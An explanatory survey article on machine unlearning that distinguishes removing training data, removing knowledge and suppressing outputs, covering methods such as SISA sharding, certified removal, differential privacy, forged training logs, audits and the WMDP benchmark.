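# Removing training data and removing knowledge as goals of machine unlearning

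## What a request to unlearn can ask for

Machine unlearning is research on removing something from a model after training. Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* for a fairly narrow job, in which somebody withdraws a piece of data and the model's operator has to undo its effect on the model. Researchers now also use the term for the much broader job of removing a body of knowledge from a model, such as the dangerous parts of virology, whichever documents it came from. Different people want these two things and would check the result differently. The first job also starts from a list of documents, which may not exist for the second.

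### How documents become parameters

A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, and training is the search for good values. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe the usual procedure. The training program first gives every weight a random value. It then draws an example from the training data, lets the model make a prediction, and scores the error as a number *L*, the loss. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the example is a stretch of text and the prediction is the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. For each weight *w* the program works out how the loss would change if *w* changed slightly, and takes a small step the other way:

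*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η, the learning rate, is a small constant. The program repeats this step over the whole corpus. It never saves a copy of the text, and a developer could delete the documents after training without affecting the model.

Training leaves a model with a set of statistical relationships learned from the data, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain to a legal readership in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. Some of these relationships are so strong that the model can generate a passage from its training text word for word. Researchers call this memorization, meaning what a model can do on an example only because that example was in its training data. To estimate how much a model can memorize, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models, some of them on random data, which leaves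 nothing to learn except the data itself. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 675 megabytes for their largest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters. When the training set exceeded this capacity, the models memorized less about particular examples and began to generalize, using patterns that many examples share.

Deleting from a database is easy by comparison. Google had taken 171,183 links out of its search results by October 2014, Cao and Yang report, after the European Union's highest court recognized a "right to be forgotten". Each link was an entry that somebody could find and strike out. A model has no such entry for a document, and Bourtoule and colleagues give several reasons why nobody can work backwards to one:

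- There is no efficient way to measure what a single example did to the weights of a deep network.
- Every update starts from the weights that all earlier updates produced, so the effect of one example runs on into everything after it.
- The examples arrive in random order, and two runs on the same data end with different weights.
- Many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so the finished weights need not betray whether a given document was there.

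An operator who saved a copy of the model just before training on the document can go back to that copy and repeat all the later training without the document. Otherwise, the convincing remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without it.

### Three goals

Most of the terms used in unlearning are defined in relation to retraining. The *forget set* is the examples that an unlearning method has to remove. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data, which should keep its influence. The *retrained model* is what a developer would get by training from scratch on only the retain set. Because each training run produces a different model, the term refers to the distribution of models that this retraining could produce.

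*Data removal* means undoing the influence that the listed examples had on a model. It succeeds if the result is close enough, in a mathematically precise sense, to a model retrained without them. *Knowledge removal* means eliminating a body of knowledge or a skill from a model, regardless of which documents it came from. *Output suppression* means making a model, or the system around it, less likely to produce certain content, whatever the model's parameters contain. For example, a filter can check a chatbot's answers before the user sees them.

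Removing training data and removing knowledge can call for different answers to the same test question. A model retrained without the forget set may still get a question about it partly right, because other documents contain relevant information. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", that a model that refuses every such question gets a perfect forgetting score on many benchmarks, even though it behaves quite differently from the retrained model.

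### A phone number, a novel and a field of know-how

Suppose a woman finds that a chatbot gives out her private phone number. She makes the request herself, and in the European Union she can cite the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though lawyers still dispute how far that right applies to trained models. Requests like hers started the field. Cao and Yang listed privacy first among their motives, ahead of security (an attacker may have planted bad examples in the training data) and convenience. As an example of the last, a member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he kept receiving news about the show even after deleting the search. Four years later, Bourtoule and colleagues described the problem as a game between an honest service provider and its users, any of whom may revoke access to their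 data.

The operator can list the pages that contain the phone number by searching the training text for its digits, though the search might miss a page with odd formatting. Because a phone number is arbitrary, if the search finds every page that contains it, a model retrained without those pages has nothing from which to work it out. In that case, data removal and knowledge removal are almost the same.

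People can still disagree about what counts as successful unlearning. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, prefer a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a certificate that it will not reveal private facts about them to one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts. The woman with the phone number might well agree. But Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a deletion request under the GDPR may have nothing to do with the model's outputs. Trying to suppress information in cases like this can also risk exposing it. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of an obscure person's address. To tell a chatbot not to reveal the address, the operator must write it into the chatbot's instructions, from which it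 may leak.

The second request comes from a novelist or publisher who wants one novel removed from a model. It entered the literature in 2023, when generative models had already been trained on a great deal of copyrighted text. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) set out to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. Their procedure took about one hour of GPU time, compared with more than 184,000 for the model's original training. They defined the books as the forget set and aimed to imitate a model retrained without them, which is, strictly speaking, data removal. They therefore needed to know what such a model would have predicted for every token in the books.

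They approximated the answer in two ways. First they trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which predictions became more likely, since those probably depended on the books. Then they used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to help compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the series, with generic substitutes ("Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts"), and recorded what Llama 2 predicted on the substituted text. Finally they trained Llama 2 to make these generic predictions on the original text. Penalizing correct predictions had not worked well, because most words in a novel are ordinary English. A penalty on "Harry" after "Hello. My name is", for example, damages the model's handling of introductions in general. After the training, the model described Harry Potter's two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon, and its scores on standard benchmarks dropped only slightly.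 A follow-up, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), reported that the removal was harder than these results suggested.

The talking cat is a successful answer only if the aim was to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from every source. A publisher can list all the editions of a novel, but a famous novel also leaves traces in reviews, plot summaries, quotations and fan sites. Liu remarks that merely finding every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens would take a great deal of work, and that a newspaper cannot list all the quotations and rewordings of its articles. A model retrained without the seven books, but with everything readers have written about them, would presumably still name Ron and Hermione, so the cat is a wrong answer if the forget set is the books.

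The publisher may instead want the model to stop printing the text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) recovered large amounts of several popular novels still under copyright from models that anyone can download. They also showed that one seed passage can be enough to make a model regenerate a heavily memorized book.

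The third request targets know-how about making pathogens more dangerous. It typically comes from the model's developer, or from a government or safety researcher pressing the developer to act. Nobody is withdrawing anything, and the scientists who wrote the relevant papers have usually not complained. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the party who submits a removal request from the one who approves it and the one who carries it out, but here a single company can fill all three roles.

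Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) turned unlearning in this direction with *The WMDP Benchmark*. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, including research on enhancing potential pandemic pathogens. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. Li and colleagues observed that earlier unlearning methods had mostly erased specific samples or facts, whereas they wanted to remove knowledge of entire domains. They consider unlearning successful if the model scores low on these questions and as well as before on general tests. Because users can often trick a model out of refusing, they hoped to remove the knowledge itself, so that a user who got past the refusals still couldn't obtain it.

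Deciding which knowledge to remove is difficult. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The first is general science, which the model should keep as far as possible. The second is expert material such as advanced virology, which the benchmark tests. The third is weapons knowledge, which they hope to put out of reach by removing the expert material it builds on. Much of the expert material is dual-use, with both legitimate and harmful uses, and removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers. Li and colleagues suggest that developers keep an unrestricted model for approved users such as virologists.

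Nobody can list all the documents that a model's knowledge came from, either. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer can remove a particular paper on designing viruses from the training data, but has no comparable way to remove a general idea that a model has learned from many sources. Xu and colleagues likewise observe that a fact or a capability may come from records nobody has identified. Researchers usually collect or generate sample texts about the target instead and treat them as the forget set, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It takes an experiment to find out how well those samples represent the knowledge to be removed.

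### Competing names for the goals

By 2024, "unlearning" covered all three requests. Liu was already distinguishing the unlearning of known examples from the unlearning of concepts, and Bogen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, distinguished removal from suppression. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) separates the exact deletion of training traces from changes in behavior and treats them as answers to different questions. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) distinguish methods that remove an image classifier's internal features for a class from methods that only stop the classifier from naming it. Most of the 12 methods they examined did the latter. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) coined the word "untraining" for data removal.

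The table matches these terms to the three goals as closely as possible. A dash means the work has no separate term for that goal.

| Work | Data removal | Knowledge removal | Output suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | example unlearning | concept or knowledge unlearning | – |
| Bogen and colleagues | targeted removal | – | targeted suppression |
| Qiu and colleagues | sample-level unlearning | entity-level unlearning | – |
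| *Unlearning at Scale* | trace deletion | – | behavioral forgetting |
| Jang and Lee | – | deletion | suppression |
| Yoon and colleagues | machine unlearning, or dataset-defined deletion | policy-defined behavior control | policy-defined behavior control (suppression, refusal, filters) |
| Triantafillou and colleagues | untraining | unlearning | – |

Anyone who reads both papers could easily confuse the last two rows, because the papers use "unlearning" differently. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for data removal, so they classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression. Triantafillou and colleagues use the same word for knowledge removal. "Deletion" can also cause confusion, since in the survey by Xu and colleagues "data deletion" means erasing the source record, whether or not the model changes.

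The distinction between the two goals matters only if a method can achieve one without the other. The phone number example suggests that removing data can also remove knowledge when the list of data is complete and nothing else implies the fact. The examples of the novel and the pathogens make that look doubtful as a general rule. Yoon and colleagues offer a case for testing the reverse, whether removing knowledge also removes the data's influence. A developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. The model might then fail every question in that collection but still solve other hard problems with a general skill it acquired from the solutions, which would mean they still influence it.

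## Proofs that a training example has been removed

Data removal has a much more developed mathematical theory than knowledge removal or output suppression. Researchers developed it mostly on small models, such as classifiers for handwritten digits, and used the retrained model as their standard. Since retraining can produce many different models, the theory compares the probability that unlearning produces a given model with the probability that retraining produces the same one.

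### Exact unlearning

Let *D* be the training data, *D*_f the forget set, *A* the training algorithm and *U* the unlearning algorithm. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) gives the strictest standard in one line. Unlearning is exact if and only if

P( *U*(*D*, *D*_f, *A*(*D*)) ) = P( *A*(*D* \ *D*_f) )

Here P is the distribution over models, and *D* \ *D*_f is the retain set. Training on all the data and then unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as training on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch meets this standard trivially, so research focuses on methods that meet it with less computation.

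For some models, the operator can easily compute what retraining without the deleted data would produce. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a "model" that is just the average of *n* numbers. To delete *m* of them, the operator multiplies the average by *n*, subtracts the *m* numbers and divides by *n* − *m*. The result is the retrained average, and the operator doesn't need to have kept the other data. Cao and Yang's original method works the same way for learning algorithms that use the data only through a small number of sums. It doesn't work for neural networks, because each training step depends on the ones before it.

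### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues therefore changed the training. Their method, SISA (for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), confines each example to a small part of the model from the start:

1. The operator divides the *N* training examples at random into *S* shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. The operator trains a separate model on each shard. These models exchange no information, so an example can influence only one of them.
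3. Within each shard, the training goes in stages. The operator divides the shard into *R* slices, trains on the first slice, saves the weights, continues on the first two slices, saves again, and so on.
4. To make a prediction, the operator lets all *S* models vote or averages their predictions.

When someone requests a deletion, the operator finds the shard and slice that contain the example and loads the weights saved just before that slice was added. The operator then repeats the rest of the training for that shard's model without the example. The other models don't need retraining because they weren't trained on it.

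Suppose there are a million examples, with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, the numbers Bourtoule and colleagues used in their main tests. After one deletion, retraining from scratch takes 999,999 examples per pass through the data. With shards alone, it takes 49,999. Slices save nothing more if the deleted example is in the first slice, but if it is in the last, the operator repeats only the last of 50 stages, which is 25.5 times less work than retraining the whole shard. On average, a deletion with *R* slices takes 2/3 + 1/(3*R*) of the work of training the full shard, or about 67% here, equivalent to some 33,700 examples per pass. That is about a thirtieth of the work of a full retraining, and nearly all of the saving comes from the shards. Slices speed up the average deletion by at most a factor of 1.5, however many there are.

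The savings shrink when many requests arrive together. With *S* shards, the chance that none of *K* requests affects a given shard is (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. For 20 shards and 60 requests this is about 5%, so the operator has to retrain on about 95% of the data. Accordingly, Bourtoule and colleagues saw no speed-up beyond about three requests per shard. They considered this acceptable because data on requests to Google suggested that people would ask to delete only about one data point in a million.

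In tests with deletion requests for about 0.003% of the data, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. SISA did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, because each small model was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting from a network already trained on public data reduced such losses to under one point in a test with ten shards, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the public data. A developer who applied SISA to a large language model from the beginning would have a group of models, each trained on a fraction of the corpus.

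The guarantee also holds only if deletion requests don't depend on the models the operator has published. Someone who requests deletion because of what a published model revealed breaks this condition. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proposes a fix that involves drawing the shards independently of one another.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave up exact equality in return for speed. Their removal mechanism *M* takes a trained model and an example *x*, and changes the weights directly. It performs *ε-certified removal* if, for every dataset *D*, every example *x* in it and every set *T* of possible models,

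e^(−ε) ≤ P( *M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *T* ) / P( *A*(*D* \ *x*) ∈ *T* ) ≤ e^ε

*T* could be all the models that recite a certain phone number. The probability that removal produces such a model and the probability that retraining does can differ by at most a factor of e^ε. The two probabilities are equal when ε = 0. They can differ by about 10% when ε = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 when ε = 1, and by a factor of 22,000 when ε = 10, which is almost no guarantee.

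Weights that are close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a removed example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues imagine a linear model in which each training example has a feature that no other example has. The weight on that feature is zero unless the example was in the training data. If removal leaves the weight at 0.001, the model is extremely close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at that weight knows the example was there.

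Their mechanism is for linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights *w*\* with the lowest total loss, including a penalty of strength λ on large weights. At this minimum the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Take away *x*, whose contribution to the gradient is Δ, and what remains adds up to −Δ instead of zero. A Newton step then moves the weights to where the remaining gradients would cancel again if the loss were exactly quadratic:

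*w*⁻ = *w*\* + *H*⁻¹Δ

*H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining examples, and it describes how that loss curves in every direction. In least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so the step gives exactly the retrained model. In logistic regression, a standard method for classification, the step leaves a small gradient. Guo and colleagues prove that the length of this gradient is at most 4γ*C*²/(λ²(*n* − 1)), where *C* bounds the size of any single example's gradient and γ bounds how fast the curvature changes. The bound shrinks as the training set size *n* or the penalty strength λ grows.

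Even a small leftover gradient can reveal the removed example, since its direction may depend on *x*. The operator hides it with noise, which must be added during the original training, before anyone requests a deletion. Training minimizes the usual loss plus *b*ᵀ*w*, where *b* is a random vector. Suppose the model has a leftover gradient *u* after the Newton step. Retraining would have produced exactly this model if the operator had drawn *b* − *u* instead of *b*. If *u* is short compared with the spread of the noise, the two draws were almost equally likely, so the model was almost equally likely to come from removal or from retraining. The bound on *u* and the amount of noise together determine ε.

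With the common bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, an unlucky draw can break the bound. Guo and colleagues allow for this in a second version of the definition, (ε, δ)-certified removal:

P( *M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *T* ) ≤ e^ε · P( *A*(*D* \ *x*) ∈ *T* ) + δ

The same must hold with removal and retraining swapped. Roughly, δ is the probability that the e^ε bound fails. In the experiments, δ is one in 10,000.

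Errors from successive removals add up, so the operator keeps a running total of the error bounds and retrains from scratch when the total exceeds what the noise can hide. On scene photographs, Guo and colleagues accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% so that they could make more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took about half a second, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Among handwritten 3s and 8s, the largest corrections were for misshapen digits, whose details a model tends to memorize, while typical digits needed very small ones.

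A second Newton step reduces the error further. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), which concerns logistic regression with about as many parameters *p* as examples, the error scales as *p*^(−0.5) after one step and *p*^(−1.5) after two. A certificate still requires the noise in both cases.

The proof requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. With the penalty on large weights, the bowl has exactly one lowest point, so retraining with a given noise vector has only one possible result. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training without the example might have ended in a different one. The slope and curvature at the model's current weights aren't enough to tell whether it would have. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported. When they used neural networks, they applied the Newton step only to a final linear layer and trained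 the layers below it either on public data or with differential privacy.

### Differential privacy and the number of deletions

The inequality in certified removal comes from differential privacy, an older standard from research on confidential databases. Differential privacy applies the inequality to the training algorithm, so that adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any set of models by at most a factor of e^ε. If a training algorithm has this property, the operator can satisfy certified removal without changing the model. Guo and colleagues note that the converse is false. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which stores its examples and compares new cases with them, isn't differentially private, but the operator can delete an example from it perfectly by erasing the entry.

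Differential privacy tends to reduce accuracy a lot, because it protects every example, whether or not anyone asks to have it removed. On the house numbers, a network trained entirely with differential privacy was 22.7% accurate at ε ≈ 0.1. Accuracy was 71.2% when Guo and colleagues trained only the lower layers with differential privacy and used their own removal mechanism for the last layer. Both models could handle ten removals.

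Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept either approach as unlearning. They argue that a person who asks for deletion wants her data to have no influence, but any ε above zero allows some, and differential privacy with ε = 0 would prevent the model from learning anything. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the request. If she wants nobody to be able to tell that her data was used, a small ε is about as good as zero. If she objects to the use itself, leaving the model unchanged does little to address her objection.

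Sekhari and colleagues asked how many examples can be removed before the model gets noticeably worse. Their version of (ε, δ)-unlearning covers sets of up to *m* examples. It compares two runs of the unlearning algorithm, one that removes the set from a model trained on everything and one that receives an empty removal request for a model trained without the set, so the original training needs no noise. They define the *deletion capacity* as the largest *m* for which the model's expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible, even if the *m* examples are those whose removal harms the model most.

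For convex losses with *n* examples and *d* parameters, differential privacy alone gives a deletion capacity of about *n*/√*d*, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An unlearning algorithm that takes into account which examples are being deleted can reach about *n*/*d*^(1/4). With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, that would be 100,000 deletions instead of 10,000. The algorithm needs only stored statistics whose size doesn't grow with the number of examples. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for methods based on differential privacy.

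Sekhari and colleagues also prove that for some problems the capacity stays below a fixed fraction of *n*, even if the unlearning algorithm has the whole retain set. For example, suppose the data are fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and the model is their average. If everyone whose toss was a 1 asks for their data to be deleted, perfect unlearning gives an average of 0, which is far from the true mean of 1/2.

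How much the operator must store is a separate problem. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies unlearning algorithms that receive only the trained model and the forget set. If the model is the median of the training data, for example, the datasets {1, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6} both give the model 5. After 6 is deleted, the right answer is 3 for the first dataset and 4.5 for the second, but an algorithm that receives only the model 5 and the request to delete 6 cannot determine which to return. The paper derives lower bounds on the resulting error for several standard learning methods. It concludes that a model built for this kind of deletion may have to retain more information about its training data than an ordinarily trained model would, which conflicts with the goal of protecting privacy.

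In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) aim instead to store less. They consider the usual definition of unlearning too strict because it protects against an attacker who might know the whole retain set, so their definition protects only against an attacker who can see what the system has stored. They give an exact unlearning algorithm for linear classification that meets this weaker standard and uses only selected examples.

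### Proofs for neural networks

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that only a handful of methods have certificates for genuinely non-convex losses. One is model clipping, by Koloskova and colleagues, which continues training on the retain set with added noise and a limit on the size of the weights. Another is Mu and Klabjan's rewind-to-delete, which returns to an earlier saved version of the model and trains onward without the forget set. The formal analysis of rewind-to-delete covers only training that uses all the data at every step, whereas large networks are trained on small batches.

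The definition behind these certificates requires the unlearned model to be hard to distinguish from the output of a reference procedure that uses only the retain set, but that procedure needn't be the operator's ordinary training. An operator who replaced every weight with a random number would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. The certificate therefore shows that the forget set's influence is gone, but an operator who also wants a model as good as the retrained one has to check that separately.

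Most unlearning methods used on large language models have no certificate. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, observe that certified methods typically need access to the retain data or special preparations during training. The usual methods for language models work mainly from the forget set, and their result can depend on the order of the model's training stages. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed three families of gradient-based methods for language models and found none that produces a model equivalent to a retrained one.

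### The same weights from different data

An outsider can't tell from any of this whether an operator has really removed a training example. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the model's weights can't establish this either.

Each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples. Different batches can have the same average, or nearly so, just as 1 and 5 have the same average as 2 and 4. A dishonest operator can therefore go through the record of the training run, find every batch that contains the unwanted example, and look for a substitute batch without it that would have changed the weights in the same way, up to a small numerical error. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They prove that such substitutes exist under realistic assumptions and find them in experiments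 with standard models and datasets. The weights don't change, but the operator now has a plausible record of training that never used the example.

Some researchers had counted a model as unlearned if training without the example could have produced its weights. Forging makes this definition useless, since the same model then counts as both unlearned and not unlearned. A forged log also passes a more careful check, in which the operator hands over a log of batches and intermediate weights and an auditor recomputes the steps.

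Forging is less of a problem for definitions based on distributions. Ordinary retraining could produce the same weights, but it would hardly ever draw the forged sequence of batches that leads to them. Thudi and colleagues point out that an operator who also rigs how batches are drawn can make even the distributions match. They conclude that deletion is a property of the procedure that produced the model. A certified method still gives a guarantee, but somebody has to verify that the operator ran it. For this they suggest verifiable computation, a family of techniques for proving to an outsider that a particular program was run correctly.

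### What audits can check

An auditor can at least catch false claims. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built a test that estimates how large ε must be. In each round, the auditor randomly picks about half of a pool of candidate batches, trains a model on them and the retain set, and runs the unlearning algorithm to remove those batches. The auditor then looks only at the unlearned model and guesses which batches were in the training data, and may skip doubtful ones. If the unlearning is perfect, the guesses are right half the time on average. From a higher score over many rounds, the auditor can calculate a lower bound on ε at a chosen confidence level.

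They tested this on image classification and on text by Shakespeare. Model clipping and rewind-to-delete had very small lower bounds, consistent with their proofs. Several methods without proofs had lower bounds that frequently exceeded 50 to 60, including gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and plain further training on the retain set. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, these methods don't achieve certified removal with a useful ε. Koloskova helped design both the audit and one of the methods that passed it, but the code is public, and the gap between the two groups of methods is too wide to be a matter of judgment.

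A low score doesn't prove a low ε, because a better auditor might guess more successfully. The test also requires many rounds of training and unlearning, with known starting weights and a known order of the data. This is manageable for an image classifier but hardly practical for a language model that takes months to train.

Auditors of large models usually have no retrained model for comparison, because the operator used unlearning to avoid retraining. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions tied to a retrained model as generally not auditable for this reason, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that a model can pass one check and fail another, which allows a provider to publish only the favorable result.

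Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want providers to produce evidence of deletion themselves. The provider measures how much less likely the model is to give the original answers after unlearning, and checks whether this drop separates the forget set from the retain set. None of the eleven unlearning methods for language models they tested did well on this measure while also forgetting the data, keeping the model's other abilities and hiding from users which data had been removed.

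Their remedy shows that a system can do well on such an audit without deletion. They first train the unlearned model directly on the audit measure to widen the gap. The system that users see then drafts its answers with the *original* model and rejects drafts whose gap is too large. Its audit scores reach the level of a retrained model, but this report classes the method as output suppression because the original model, with everything it learned from the forget set, is still running.

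### What a valid proof guarantees

Suppose an operator runs a certified procedure, with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, on a model that meets its conditions. If a test for whether a model was trained on the removed example wrongly flags 1% of models retrained without it, the test will flag at most about 1.1% of unlearned models. This bound holds for every test of the unlearned model, including attacks not yet invented, whereas an experiment can only rule out the attacks that somebody tried. A certificate for one example gives a weaker bound for many documents, and it doesn't cover an attacker who kept the original model and can compare it with the unlearned one.

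Within those limits, the operator can promise that the unlearned model behaves almost as a retrained one would, whatever that behavior is. If the woman's phone number also appears on a page outside the forget set, a retrained model might recite it, and a perfectly unlearned model would then recite it just as often.

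## Why the proofs do not cover knowledge and skills

A certificate of removal covers only the documents on a list, and its guarantee weakens as the list gets longer. The standard for removal is a model retrained without those documents. These limits aren't a problem for a woman who wants her phone number removed. For a subject such as virology, though, nobody can list every relevant document, even a partial list may run to thousands, and a model retrained without those documents may still be able to answer questions about the subject.

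### The documents behind a skill

Somebody must first decide which knowledge to remove from the model. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Such questions can't be answered from the training data, so Yoon and colleagues treat them as a matter of policy.

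The operator then works from a sample of the documents the policy covers. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this sample as a partial proxy for what people want removed.

Triantafillou and colleagues build their distinction between "untraining" and "unlearning" on this gap. Training, in their account, reduces a model's error on a finite dataset. Learning means that the model also does well on new examples of the same kind. Untraining should therefore undo the effect of particular examples, and unlearning should undo what the model generalized from them. Let *D*_f be the forget set, as before, and let *D*_b be every example in the training data *D* that shows some behavior or concept. The operator gives the algorithm *U* the same forget set in both cases, but the targets differ:

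- Untraining: *U*(*D*, *D*_f, *A*(*D*)) should be hard to tell apart from *A*(*D* \ *D*_f).
- Unlearning: *U*(*D*, *D*_f, *A*(*D*)) should be hard to tell apart from *A*(*D* \ *D*_b).

The first line is data removal, and the certificates described above apply to it. The second is a version of knowledge removal in which the algorithm sees some examples of a concept and must remove the effect of the rest too. If the forget set contains every example, the two targets are the same, as with the phone number. Triantafillou and colleagues call their second definition a sketch. They leave open how to measure "hard to tell apart" and offer no algorithm that provably meets the definition.

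They also considered the existing names "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", but rejected them because it is unclear whether these names refer to the procedure or to its outcome. An operator who wants to remove a concept also supplies data, and the same procedure might change nothing, remove one data point's influence or remove a whole concept.

Algorithms built for a complete list of the data to remove can do very badly with an incomplete one. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which methods designed for data removal failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted training examples. This is hardly a fault in the methods, since even a model retrained without the listed examples would still have learned from the other corrupted ones.

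Researchers often work on language models whose training data they can't inspect, so the sample texts may not be in that data, in which case there is nothing to remove. Some abilities also have no natural *D*_b. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which an image model could learn from almost any photographs, and they accept that their definition doesn't apply to it. A language model's ability to debug code or plan an experiment seems closer to edge detection than to knowledge of Harry Potter.

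### A thousand documents at once

Suppose somebody does produce a complete list, and it has a thousand documents on it. Differential privacy with parameter ε covers the removal of one record. To compare a model trained on all the data with one trained without *k* records, imagine removing the records one at a time. Each removal allows a further factor of e^ε, so for any set *T* of models,

P( *A*(*D*) ∈ *T* ) ≤ e^(*k*ε) · P( *A*(*D* \ *D*_f) ∈ *T* )

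This is known as group privacy. Triantafillou and colleagues mention it in a footnote, but it matters a great deal for large forget sets. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one record and e^100, or about 3 × 10⁴³, for a thousand. The proof then allows an outcome that retraining would produce once in 10³⁶ runs to be certain after unlearning. The documents may have had little influence, but the bound is too loose to establish that.

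The small failure probability δ grows as well. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The standard formula for *k* sequences multiplies δ by (e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At 13 sequences, δ is greater than 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee also counts repeated copies of a sequence separately, and the training mixture could include a document up to seven times. A document long enough to fill two sequences could therefore account for 14 by itself.

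Some methods avoid this growth. SISA is exact no matter how many examples the operator deletes, but it would save almost no retraining computation if a thousand documents to be deleted were scattered across its shards. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) notes that the larger deletion capacity Sekhari and colleagues proved is available only to algorithms that take into account which examples are deleted.

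A large deletion capacity, however, would be of little help to someone who wants to remove virology. Deletions count toward it only while the model still does well on new data from the same distribution as the original training data, which includes virology. If virology makes up a noticeable share of that distribution, a model that lost the subject would count as damaged.

### What the retrained model still knows

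If the operator has a perfect certificate (ε = 0), the unlearned model is exactly as good as the retrained model at everything, including the subject of the forget set.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes that contains several circles and only a few stars. The original model classifies all of them correctly. The forget set consists of one star and two circles. After perfect untraining, the model gets the star wrong, because it has few other stars to learn from, but it still gets both circles right. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong and every other shape right.

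The effect of untraining depends on how much the examples in the forget set influence the model's predictions on those same examples and on others. If both influences are small, untraining leaves the model as it was. If only the first is large, the model fails on the forget set and nothing else changes. If both are large, the model also gets worse on examples outside the forget set. Unlearning, in contrast, should always leave the model no better on the forget set than a model never trained on the concept.

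A test designed for data removal could mislead an auditor who is checking whether knowledge has been removed. A membership inference attack, for instance, is used to infer whether a given example was in a model's training data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the attack may fail on every example in the forget set even though the model retains knowledge of the subject from other examples. This is a good result for data removal, but it shows very little about whether dangerous knowledge has been removed.

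The clearest case is a model trained with differential privacy, which an operator can leave unchanged when only one training example has to be removed. But the model may still have learned the general pattern. To unlearn that pattern, the operator would have to change the model substantially, from one that generalizes well to one with no knowledge of the subject.

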